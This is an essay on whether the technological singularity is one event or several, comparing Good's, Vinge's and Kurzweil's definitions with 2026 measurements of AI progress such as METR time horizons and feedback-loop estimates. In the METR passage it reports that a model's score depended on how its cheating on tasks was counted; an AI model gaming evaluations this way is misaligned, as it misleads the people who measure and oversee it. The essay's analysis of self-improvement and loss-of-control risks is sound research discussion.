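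To an outside observer, the simulated society would appear to speed up. At first people could record it and replay it slowly, but eventually it would be too fast to record. Hutter suspects it would come to look like random noise, because a society that used its memory efficiently would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks random. Outsiders might no longer realise that the noise had anything to do with intelligence.

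The result is different if only the minds speed up. They then have longer to think between observations, which should improve their decisions, although there may be a limit to how much they can learn from the same few facts. If the extra computing power goes into running more minds, no individual becomes more intelligent, but the society might invent things faster.

Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. That is plausible for a world sealed off from ours, but people build AI to do work in our world. They can check whether a program runs or a proof is correct without following the thinking behind it, and a machine that produced only noise would fail these checks.

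### Walsh's objections

In 2016 the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. Several of the objections in his *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) don't depend on what AI could do at the time. One is that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure the logarithm of intelligence instead. Walsh doesn't pursue this objection, and assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable scale exists.

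Walsh also asks why runaway growth should start at the human level. People vary, so "human level" could mean the average person or the most intelligent person who ever lived, and the history of science gives little reason to think we are special. This is a good objection to the claim that AGI automatically leads to superintelligence. Current models of AI research mostly avoid it because they set the threshold at the point where AI can do the research, wherever that falls on a scale of general intelligence.

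Another objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your ability to do it. Walsh's main evidence was that by 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images, but this hadn't helped anyone improve the learning algorithms, which people still designed by hand.

That evidence is now out of date. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In some situations, AI also predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work. The distinction still holds, since a system could write excellent code and have poor judgement about what to try next.

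Walsh also notes that average performance on IQ tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century, and that raising your own IQ is as hard as ever. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from human history. People invented farming, science and computers but couldn't use what they gained to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expects it to improve much faster than people did. Yudkowsky is right that human IQ is a poor guide to machines that engineers can modify, but this doesn't show how much each modification would improve them.

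Walsh's remaining objections concern limits. Some problems grow in difficulty so fast that even exponential improvements in computing make little difference, and no computer can solve problems that mathematicians have proved undecidable. These limits will apply to any AI built on ordinary computers. Walsh admits, though, that there is no particular reason to think human intelligence is close to whatever limits exist.

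### The length of tasks

Nobody can measure intelligence directly, so researchers measure things that should rise with it. The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to each system's results. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

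A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. An AI with this horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, which is not true of most jobs.

METR's earlier set of tasks became too easy. By June 2026, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

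In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). In the early years of the trend, it doubled about every seven months.

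This growth rate seems fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them.

What a doubling means is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the older tasks and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can hide periods of fast and slow improvement.

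The horizon could even become infinite without a dramatic change. Ord compares it to the average time between a machine's failures. If a machine goes from failing once in a hundred hours to once in a thousand and then to never, the average time between failures becomes infinite, but its hourly reliability rises only from 99% to 99.9% and then to 100%. An infinite time horizon would mean that an AI could do tasks of METR's kind perfectly at any length, though it might still learn more slowly than a person or be less creative.

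### Combined indices and efficiency

Other researchers combine many tests into one index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by researchers from the forecasting organisation Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score. The difference between the two predicts how well the model will do on the test. This lets researchers compare models that never took the same tests. But the scale has no natural zero, because adding 50 to every model's score and every test's difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. A model that scores 150 therefore isn't one and a half times as capable as one that scores 100.

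Efficiency does allow such ratios, since a method that trains an equally capable model with half the computing power is twice as efficient. Using the Epoch and DeepMind work, Chan and colleagues estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen even faster in some cases. Epoch estimates that it has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test, though these figures also include the effect of cheaper hardware.

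The drawback is that efficiency isn't intelligence. Ord says models of growing efficiency describe an explosion of labour, because they show how many AI researchers a company could run, not how clever each would be. He thinks this makes them a cautious estimate, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct measure is the speed of AI research. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in almost all technical work.

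The share of research work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would take 74% as long, which is only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller, because people have to check what AI produces.

Experiments can measure how much a newer model speeds up AI research. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the change of model alone. But this was one task with a clear measure of success, and most research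 projects consist of many different tasks.

A heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the same article reports that when METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve in hours or days.

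A runaway requires the speed-up in research to keep increasing because of the progress it has already produced. Doubling the speed of research once is a very large gain, but it isn't a runaway by itself. If software efficiency used to double every nine months and now doubles every four and a half, it is still growing exponentially, at a faster constant rate.

### The feedback threshold

Whether that happens depends on a race between two effects. Better software gives a company more AI researchers, but it also uses up the easy improvements, so the next one takes more work. Current models usually describe this with an equation like

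dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much more progress extra researchers produce. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles whenever A does.

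Each doubling of A then multiplies the research output by 2^λ and the work needed for the next doubling by 2^β. The next doubling takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller. Researchers write the ratio λ/β as r, so the threshold between the two cases is r = 1.

The table shows a case just above the threshold and one just below it. In all three columns β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The figures are multiples of the starting efficiency.

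| After | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 years | 93 | 256 | 2,150 |
| 5 years | 820 | 10,300 | 5 billion |

When r is 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after 5.6 years. When r is 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so growth gradually slows. Yet after a year the two differ by only about a quarter, and researchers would struggle to measure the difference.

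Physical limits make the contrast less extreme. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that a software explosion starting from GPT-6 could make AI about 100,000 times more efficient, though diminishing returns might set in earlier. If r were 1.1, reaching that limit would take just under four years, and research would by then be about three times as fast as at the start. If r were 0.9, it would take about eleven years, and research would have slowed to a third of its original speed. Even a company just below the threshold would therefore end up with far better AI, and a company just above it would not see a takeoff within hours.

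How long each cycle takes also matters. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because a small share of them came out late. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, with the same growth per generation, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the slow part could be training, since a large training run can take three months or more.

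#### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90% ranges were wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of the three include values well below 1.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, research would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, making a year's worth of today's progress in five weeks. The formula would reach infinity less than two months later. Chan, whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, writes with them that real limits would prevent this.

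The value of λ, 1.40, is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just below the threshold.

A likely reason for the high figure is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r too high, but they also list reasons it could be too low, including that the estimates mostly ignore improvements made after a model's main training. Ho and Whitfill also had to count researchers from published papers, which leaves out anyone whose company keeps its work secret.

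#### Is computing power the bottleneck?

The calculation above assumes that AI researchers can make progress without more chips for experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to test this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If companies responded by using a lot more computing per researcher, then computing and researchers can probably replace each other to some extent.

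On the simplest reading of the data, research labour can make up for scarce computing power. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58, and any value above 1 means that this is possible. In that case, an explosion depends on whether λ exceeds β, the condition already described.

But the largest models have also grown, so an experiment near the size of the best model takes much more computing power than it used to. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of computing power, they estimated the elasticity at about zero. If so, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments, and an explosion through software alone would require improvements to get easier to find as software improves. If improvements did get easier to find, human researchers could already have caused an explosion.

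The data don't show which reading is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Which reading is right depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Developers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases.

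#### Work that AI still can't do

Most of these estimates also assume that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that happens. In its model, better technology lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on each other, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. An intelligence explosion therefore requires AI both to become more efficient and to take over the remaining human tasks quickly.

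*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds other possible bottlenecks, including shortages of data and of computing power for training. Chan and colleagues draw on this work to conclude that AI hasn't yet improved research productivity enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

Forethought's 2025 report depends less on an exact threshold. It estimates that AI's total research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, more than 600 times as fast as human research effort. Even if AI progress became a hundred times slower, the report argues, the world's total research effort would still grow far faster than before. The claim about quantity seems right, but the report measures AI effort largely by computing power and efficiency, which can grow without producing more useful research. For example, if METR's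 staff can't use any of the tests that AI designs, having 25 times as many of those tests next year won't help.

### Which claims the measurements could test

Clark's claim that AI has sharply accelerated science and technology is the easiest to test. If progress at AI companies is twice as fast as it would be without AI, and other sciences show similar gains, Clark is right, whatever happens to r. If the gains are limited to software and mathematics, the claim is too broad.

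Researchers could also test whether AI can set off an explosion through software alone. They would need to hold the number of chips and human staff fixed, or correct for their growth, and measure how long each doubling of efficiency takes. Under the central estimates, successive doublings would take about 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. If each doubling took longer than the last even after AI was doing all the research, this version of Good's hypothesis would be wrong. Machines that also designed and built their own chips might still produce an explosion.

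No such series could show that growth will become infinite, because growth can keep speeding up and still stay finite. A slow period also wouldn't rule out a later acceleration, so Ord treats measurements of r as limited evidence either way. Good's definition requires machines to be better than people in all fields, and efficiency could pass every such test without that happening.

The companies have most of the data needed for these tests. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software improves, and how they divide their spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Without the spending breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether faster progress comes from better software or from buying more chips.

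## Whether the definitions describe one event

The same measurement of AI progress can be evidence of a singularity under one definition and irrelevant under another. This would hardly matter if Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had described the same event, since evidence for one version would usually be evidence for the others. If they described different events, two people could agree on the facts, disagree about whether a singularity has begun, and both be right under the definitions they are using.

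### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) was tired of people mixing these ideas into what he called "Singularity paste", so he sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological advances help produce further advances, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive.

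Vinge represents the event horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, but technology will soon improve on them and make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after a superhuman mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as intelligent as that mind to know what it would do.

The intelligence explosion school includes Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that minds more intelligent than any human could use their intelligence to improve themselves further. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

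Yudkowsky says the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, well past the arrival of AI that is smarter than people. Making any prediction about that period contradicts the strong event horizon claim, and assuming that progress will keep its old pace when much faster minds are doing the work contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim. The event horizon and intelligence explosion schools also conflict with each other, since "machines will reach superintelligence before they hit physical limits" is a prediction about the world after machines surpass us.

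Kurzweil's dates have this problem. He expects AI to reach the human level around 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045, so his curves have to hold for sixteen years after AI reaches that level. Good's and Vinge's definitions are easier to reconcile than the strong claims suggest, because Good's 1965 paragraph gives no speed for the explosion, and by 1998 Vinge admitted that he had no conclusive argument for the strict limit to prediction.

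Yudkowsky also does not count a bare definition as a school, because a school needs premises that lead to a conclusion. His example is an old Extropian definition of the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Anything that speeds up and later slows down has such a moment, and Yudkowsky asks what is supposed to follow from that.

### A quantity, its growth and a break

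Thorstad uses a scheme from a 2012 overview by Eden and colleagues, in which a singularity hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, a claim that the quantity's growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

Good's argument fits the scheme well. The quantity is machine intelligence, it grows because each machine designs a better one, and the discontinuity comes when machines become far more intelligent than people. Kurzweil's account fits if "accelerate" means only that the yearly gains get larger, as they do in any exponential growth. His discontinuity is in how people live, since he says the curve itself has none. A formula that reaches infinity on a date defines the quantity and its growth exactly, but not what happens to people as the date approaches.

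Vinge's definition fits the scheme badly. He cares most about the discontinuity, treats near-vertical progress as a side effect, and doesn't settle on a quantity to measure. If someone built a single superhuman machine and nothing sped up afterwards, Vinge could still say that the singularity had happened, but the scheme would not count it.

The scheme also includes events that most people wouldn't call singularities. Output per person in Britain began to grow faster around the start of the nineteenth century, and this eventually changed how nearly everyone lived. A writer who predicted it in 1750 would have had a correct singularity hypothesis. Robin Hanson accepts this consequence. In his 2008 article on the economics of the singularity, he used the word for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, including the Big Bang, the first brains, farming and industry.

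### Four imagined futures

The definitions are easiest to compare in futures that meet some of their conditions and not others.

In the first future, AI tools make research ten times as fast for five years, which produces fifty years' worth of progress. Easy discoveries then run out, and research returns to its old pace. No machine ever surpasses people in general ability. In the second, a machine surpasses every person at nearly everything, but it can't design anything better than itself. In the third, AI improves by the same percentage every year for decades. In the fourth, biologists make some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, without help from AI.

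| Future | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil | Mathematical reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times faster research for five years | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| Superhuman AI that can't improve itself | No | Yes | No | No |
| Steady exponential growth | If machines drive it and leave us far behind | Once machines surpass us | If people merge with the machines | No |
| Enhanced human brains, no AI | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |

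Some of these answers depend on which text we use. A burst of research doesn't satisfy Good's 1965 paragraph, because no machine far surpasses human intelligence. But a tenfold speed-up might well count as the explosion of science he described in 1962. Fifty years of progress took the world from the first home computers to the AI systems of 2026. Fitting that much change into five years might satisfy Kurzweil's 2005 definition, but it would not satisfy his 2024 definition, which requires people to expand their brains.

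A superhuman machine that can't improve itself would meet Vinge's definition but not Good's, because it would not start an intelligence explosion. Vinge once called runaway improvement the essence of the singularity, but he treated it as inessential in his later reply to Bostrom, so I have put "yes" in his column.

Exponential growth would not produce a singularity in the mathematical sense, because it never becomes infinite. Whether it would produce one under the other definitions depends on more than the growth rate. If the computing that a dollar buys keeps doubling every sixteen months, as Kurzweil's sequel reports, a dollar will buy about 19,500 times as much in 2045 as it does in 2026. That figure alone would not show whether Good, Vinge or Kurzweil had been right.

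Vinge lists enhanced brains as one of four routes to a singularity. Good's argument is about machines, so enhanced brains would not count for him. Yudkowsky, who belongs to the same school, would include them if the enhanced people went on to design better enhancements. Brain implants would come close to the merger Kurzweil describes, but gene therapy would not.

None of these futures meets the definitions of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all at once. A future could meet all three if machines designed better machines until they far surpassed us, and people then connected their brains to them. Kurzweil expects roughly this, and the overlap probably explains why one word has been used for all three ideas for so long. But the definitions set different conditions, and a single event might not meet them all, so whether there is one singularity or several depends partly on how the future turns out.

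### The definitions in December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He developed it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, over about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Few mathematical results would be as impressive, so the proof is a good test of the definitions.

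The proof doesn't meet Good's definition, because it concerns one intellectual activity and his machine has to surpass people at all of them. His intelligence explosion also requires machines to design better machines, and AI still does only part of that work.

The answer is less clear under Vinge's definition. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with no conventional paper for people to read. The Lean community certified it the next day. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true before almost any of them could say why, which is a small example of the world passing beyond human understanding. This may be temporary, since Luke Sernau and collaborators have produced a version of about 76,000 lines, and VentureBeat reports that readable explanations are beginning to appear.

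The merger Kurzweil predicted has not happened, and he didn't expect it by now. But the proof makes his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 look cautious, at least in mathematics.

A single proof has no growth rate, so it can't satisfy the mathematical reading. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, points to the pace instead. In August, Claude improved a bound on how many of the relevant points, called zeros, lie on a particular line. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of them do, and the full proof came three months later. The speed is remarkable, but two results are too few to show whether progress is exponential, hyperbolic or about to slow down.

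### Who says that it has begun

In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The essay draws on all three of Yudkowsky's schools. The event horizon is Vinge's metaphor. Takeoff belongs with Good's intelligence explosion, as does Altman's description of researchers' use of AI to build better AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Altman also takes two ideas from Kurzweil: that people are climbing an exponential that is "one smooth curve", and that the merge happens slowly.

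These definitions conflict if taken strictly. Altman says we are past the horizon, but he still makes dated predictions. He correctly expected systems that figure out novel insights in 2026, and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. He also says people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Someone who accepted Vinge's limit to prediction would have no grounds for any of these claims.

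A more charitable reading is that Altman uses "event horizon" to mean a point of no return. In general relativity, an astronaut who falls through the horizon of a very large black hole notices nothing unusual at the time, which fits Altman's description of the singularity as gentle. But this reading requires evidence that nobody can turn back, and the essay gives evidence only that AI is useful and improving.

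Altman's actual claim seems close to the core claim of accelerating change. He writes that if people can do a decade of research in a year, the rate of progress will be very different. That is the same tenfold speed-up as in the first imagined future, which doesn't clearly count as a singularity under any definition in the table. He adds that in a singularity "wonders become routine". Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that this lets people treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. It is less clear what would count as evidence that it hasn't.

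When Altman said in July 2026 that we were now in the singularity, two news outlets explained the remark differently on the same day. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the point when AI can improve itself, which is close to Good's idea. Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as the point when AI surpasses humans, which is closer to Vinge's. Neither article's definition comes from the words it quotes, and readers of the two would have looked for different evidence. By December Altman was saying that humanity was on the "eve" of the singularity, eighteen months after he had said it was past the event horizon.

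After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was already here, according to Walla's *הסופר-אינטליגנציה כבר כאן* (2026), an Israeli news report. If he were right, Vinge's definition would be satisfied. But superintelligence has to cover nearly all fields, and a proof in number theory is evidence about only one.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more careful. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis, but he said that superintelligence was arriving soon, not that it had arrived. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him worrying separately that people might lose control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement and that they might lose control of a superintelligence "1000x" smarter than they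 are. He gives no unit for that figure, but he does distinguish Good's process from Vinge's outcome, which most of these statements don't.

VentureBeat concludes that we are not yet in a "post-human Singularity", because people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Good's argument doesn't include this demanding condition, since a machine could design its successor on its owner's instructions and still start an intelligence explosion. The condition fits Vinge better, since he said in 2001 that the creative impetus would no longer come from people. VentureBeat also says that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", so it must be using a second, lower threshold, presumably one for the pace of discovery.

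Bauschard's criterion for the singularity is a loop in which AI produces new knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI. Bauschard says this loop exists now and is what the word "singularity" was always about. That fairly describes Good's idea but not Vinge's, which doesn't require the loop. But such a loop existed long before 2026, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Good's argument also needs gains that keep coming without shrinking too fast.

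One of Bauschard's examples shows that AI can make an important discovery about the mathematics it runs on without improving the next AI system. In October, OpenAI released a proof that lowers the exponent of matrix multiplication, the basic operation of modern AI, from about 2.37 to at most 2.25. With the new exponent, doubling the width of two enormous matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. But the exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, and the methods behind earlier records were too slow to use on matrices of practical size, so the proof may not make AI cheaper to run.

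### The case for dropping the concept

If the definitions disagree this much, perhaps people should stop using the concept. A 2023 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* argues directly for this, using a trilemma against singularitarianism, which it defines as the belief that a singularity is likely soon and that people should act to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. The paper argues that the word "singularity" has a literal meaning, a metaphorical one, or none at all, and that each option is bad for the singularitarian.

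#### The literal reading

According to the argument, a singularity in the literal sense is an artefact of the mathematics and probably never occurs in nature. For example, a simple formula for water swirling down a drain gives the water's speed as a constant divided by its distance from the centre. The speed at the centre would therefore be infinite, which is impossible for real water.

This is correct, but it establishes less than it seems to. If the water moves at one centimetre a second when it is ten centimetres from the centre, the formula gives ten centimetres a second when it is one centimetre away, and real water does speed up a great deal as it moves inward. The formula is a decent approximation except near the centre.

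According to the trilemma, Chalmers is inconsistent because he describes growth that becomes infinite and then accepts that physical limits would stop it. I don't see the inconsistency. Someone can use the drain formula to predict that water will speed up tenfold while denying that its speed will ever be infinite. The trilemma also treats Good's account as partly literal, although his intelligence explosion doesn't require anything to become infinite.

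#### The metaphorical reading

If "singularity" is a metaphor for radical change, the trilemma's objection is that the evidence doesn't support the forecast. Singularitarians often argue that technical progress has long been accelerating, will keep accelerating for several more decades, and will then transform our bodies, minds and societies. But the same data would fit a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, as an animal population does when food runs short.

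Suppose something starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The table compares unlimited growth with logistic growth under two different ceilings.

| After | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 20 years | about 1,050,000 | 999 | about 512,000 |

Five years of data would barely reveal the lower ceiling, and ten years would not reveal the higher one. The trilemma is therefore right that past exponential growth can't show that the growth will continue. But a ceiling a million times above the starting point would allow everything Good described. Bostrom, Chalmers and Kurzweil all accept that growth has limits, and the dispute is about how high those limits are, which can't be settled by pointing to logistic curves.

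The trilemma goes further and says that exponential growth is probably the wrong hypothesis, because natural growth always levels off. The data don't establish this, since by the trilemma's own account they fit both curves. The claim assumes that the levelling off of animal populations is a law that also governs technology. Even if that were right, growth would eventually stop, but it could do so before or after machines far surpass people.

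Kurzweil's growth curves are mostly exponential, but one graph, the "Countdown to Singularity", shows the shrinking intervals between major events in evolution and technology, and the curve that fits it best is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029. A similar analysis by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027, close to the date in von Foerster's failed prediction of an infinite population. Andrey Korotayev, who studies global trends, interprets such dates as turning points after which change will slow down.

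Korotayev's turning point is close to the old Extropian definition that Yudkowsky dismissed, though Korotayev gives an argument for it. The slowdown in population growth is some evidence for it. But lists of major events are unreliable evidence, because the people who compile them know far more about recent history than about the distant past. That alone could make the intervals between recent events look short, which is a reason to distrust both the hyperbola and the slowdown that Korotayev infers from it.

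Even if the objection about logistic curves succeeded completely, it would count against a forecast of the singularity, not against the coherence of the concept. Evidence can fail to decide between two hypotheses only if both are meaningful. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell from a temperature chart which of two infections a patient has, even though both diagnoses make sense.

#### The charge of nonsense

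The remaining option is that the word "singularity" means nothing. Claims about a singularity would then be impossible to refute and, according to the trilemma, pseudoscientific. The trilemma supports this option mostly by making the others look unattractive, and gives little independent reason to think the word is meaningless.

Some versions can be refuted. Von Foerster's date for infinite population has already proved wrong, and the window Vinge predicted closes in 2030. The charge of unfalsifiability is fairer against Altman's singularity, in which wonders quietly become routine, because almost no observation could count against it.

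### A loose word for several hypotheses

The trilemma's best point is that if Hanson means an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, he could just say so instead of calling it a singularity. It compares him to Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass* that a word means whatever he chooses. The comparison is unkind, since Hanson stated his definition openly, but the advice is good. People can check a claim like "AI has doubled the speed of AI research", while "We are in the singularity" is likely to start an argument about what the word means.

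Defenders of the word "singularity" can reply that historians manage well enough with loose terms. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, how fast the British economy grew, and whether cheap coal, high wages or new science mattered most, but few think these disagreements mean it didn't happen. The name covers a family of hypotheses, which they test separately against records of prices, wages and inventions.

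A blurred boundary isn't a serious objection either. Midnight is night even though nobody can name the minute when evening ends. If AI transformed science over ten years, the transformation would have happened even if there were no correct answer to whether it began in 2025 or 2027. So Altman could be right that a singularity happens bit by bit.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution has a weakness. Historians named the Industrial Revolution after it had happened, so however they define it, they can point to the same cotton mills and steam engines and ask what caused them. Nobody can yet point to the singularity, so people can identify it only by definition, and the imagined futures show that different definitions refer to different things.

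The word is therefore ambiguous as well as vague, and the ambiguity does more harm. The word "bank" has both problems. A river bank has no exact edge, which rarely causes trouble, but confusing a river bank with a financial bank would. Similarly, it matters little whether Good's explosion starts in March or September, but it matters a great deal whether someone who announces a singularity means an explosion, a superhuman mind or an unusually productive year in mathematics.

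Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* splits the idea into three feedback loops that researchers can test: AI improves its own software, chip design, and chip production. A software explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. The software loop is the fastest because its main delay is training a new model, while the production loop has to wait for people or machines to build factories.

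Without this division, someone who thinks of "the singularity" as one thing might take evidence against a software explosion to mean that no explosion is coming. On Forethought's account, better chips could still cause one, though probably more slowly.

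## Whether the singularity can be a goal

"Singularity" can mean an ultraintelligent machine, growth that becomes infinite, or a limit on what can be predicted, so anyone who sets out to bring one about has to choose among these meanings. A person could sensibly aim at one of them even if aiming at another would make no sense.

### Four conditions

A coherent goal meets four conditions: people can describe it, they could recognise that they had reached it, they can roughly tell whether a step leads towards it or away from it, and someone has a reason to want it. Running a marathon in under four hours meets all four. "Getting back to normal" often fails the second, because people disagree about what normal was. A coherent goal may still be immoral or unachievable.

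| Condition | Ultraintelligent machine | Prediction limit | Infinite growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Fairly clear | Clear if forecasters agree on a test | Exact |
| Recognition | Yes, by wide testing | Yes, after forecasts fail | No |
| Steps towards it | Uncertain | Yes, but absurd ones count | On paper |
| A reason to want it | What the machine could do | None for the limit itself | None for infinity itself |

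Good's ultraintelligent machine is the best candidate for a goal. Nobody could test a machine at every intellectual activity, but testers could pick several hundred at random, from writing sonnets to planning bridges, and compare it with the best person at each. If the machine won them all by a wide margin, few people would insist on testing the rest. Progress towards it is harder to judge, because a line of research can improve for years and then stall before reaching the goal. Curing cancer is generally considered a coherent goal despite the same difficulty. There are also obvious reasons to want such a machine, and Good thought human survival depended on building one.

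Infinite growth is the most exactly described goal and the worst one. Every measurement gives a finite number, so no engineer could confirm that growth had become infinite. It is also hard to see what anyone would do with an infinite amount of anything. A hospital that uses computing power to design drugs might welcome a thousand times as much, but it would never need an infinite amount. People can coherently want the very high values that a hyperbolic curve reaches just before the date when it becomes infinite, but exponential growth would also reach those values at a later date.

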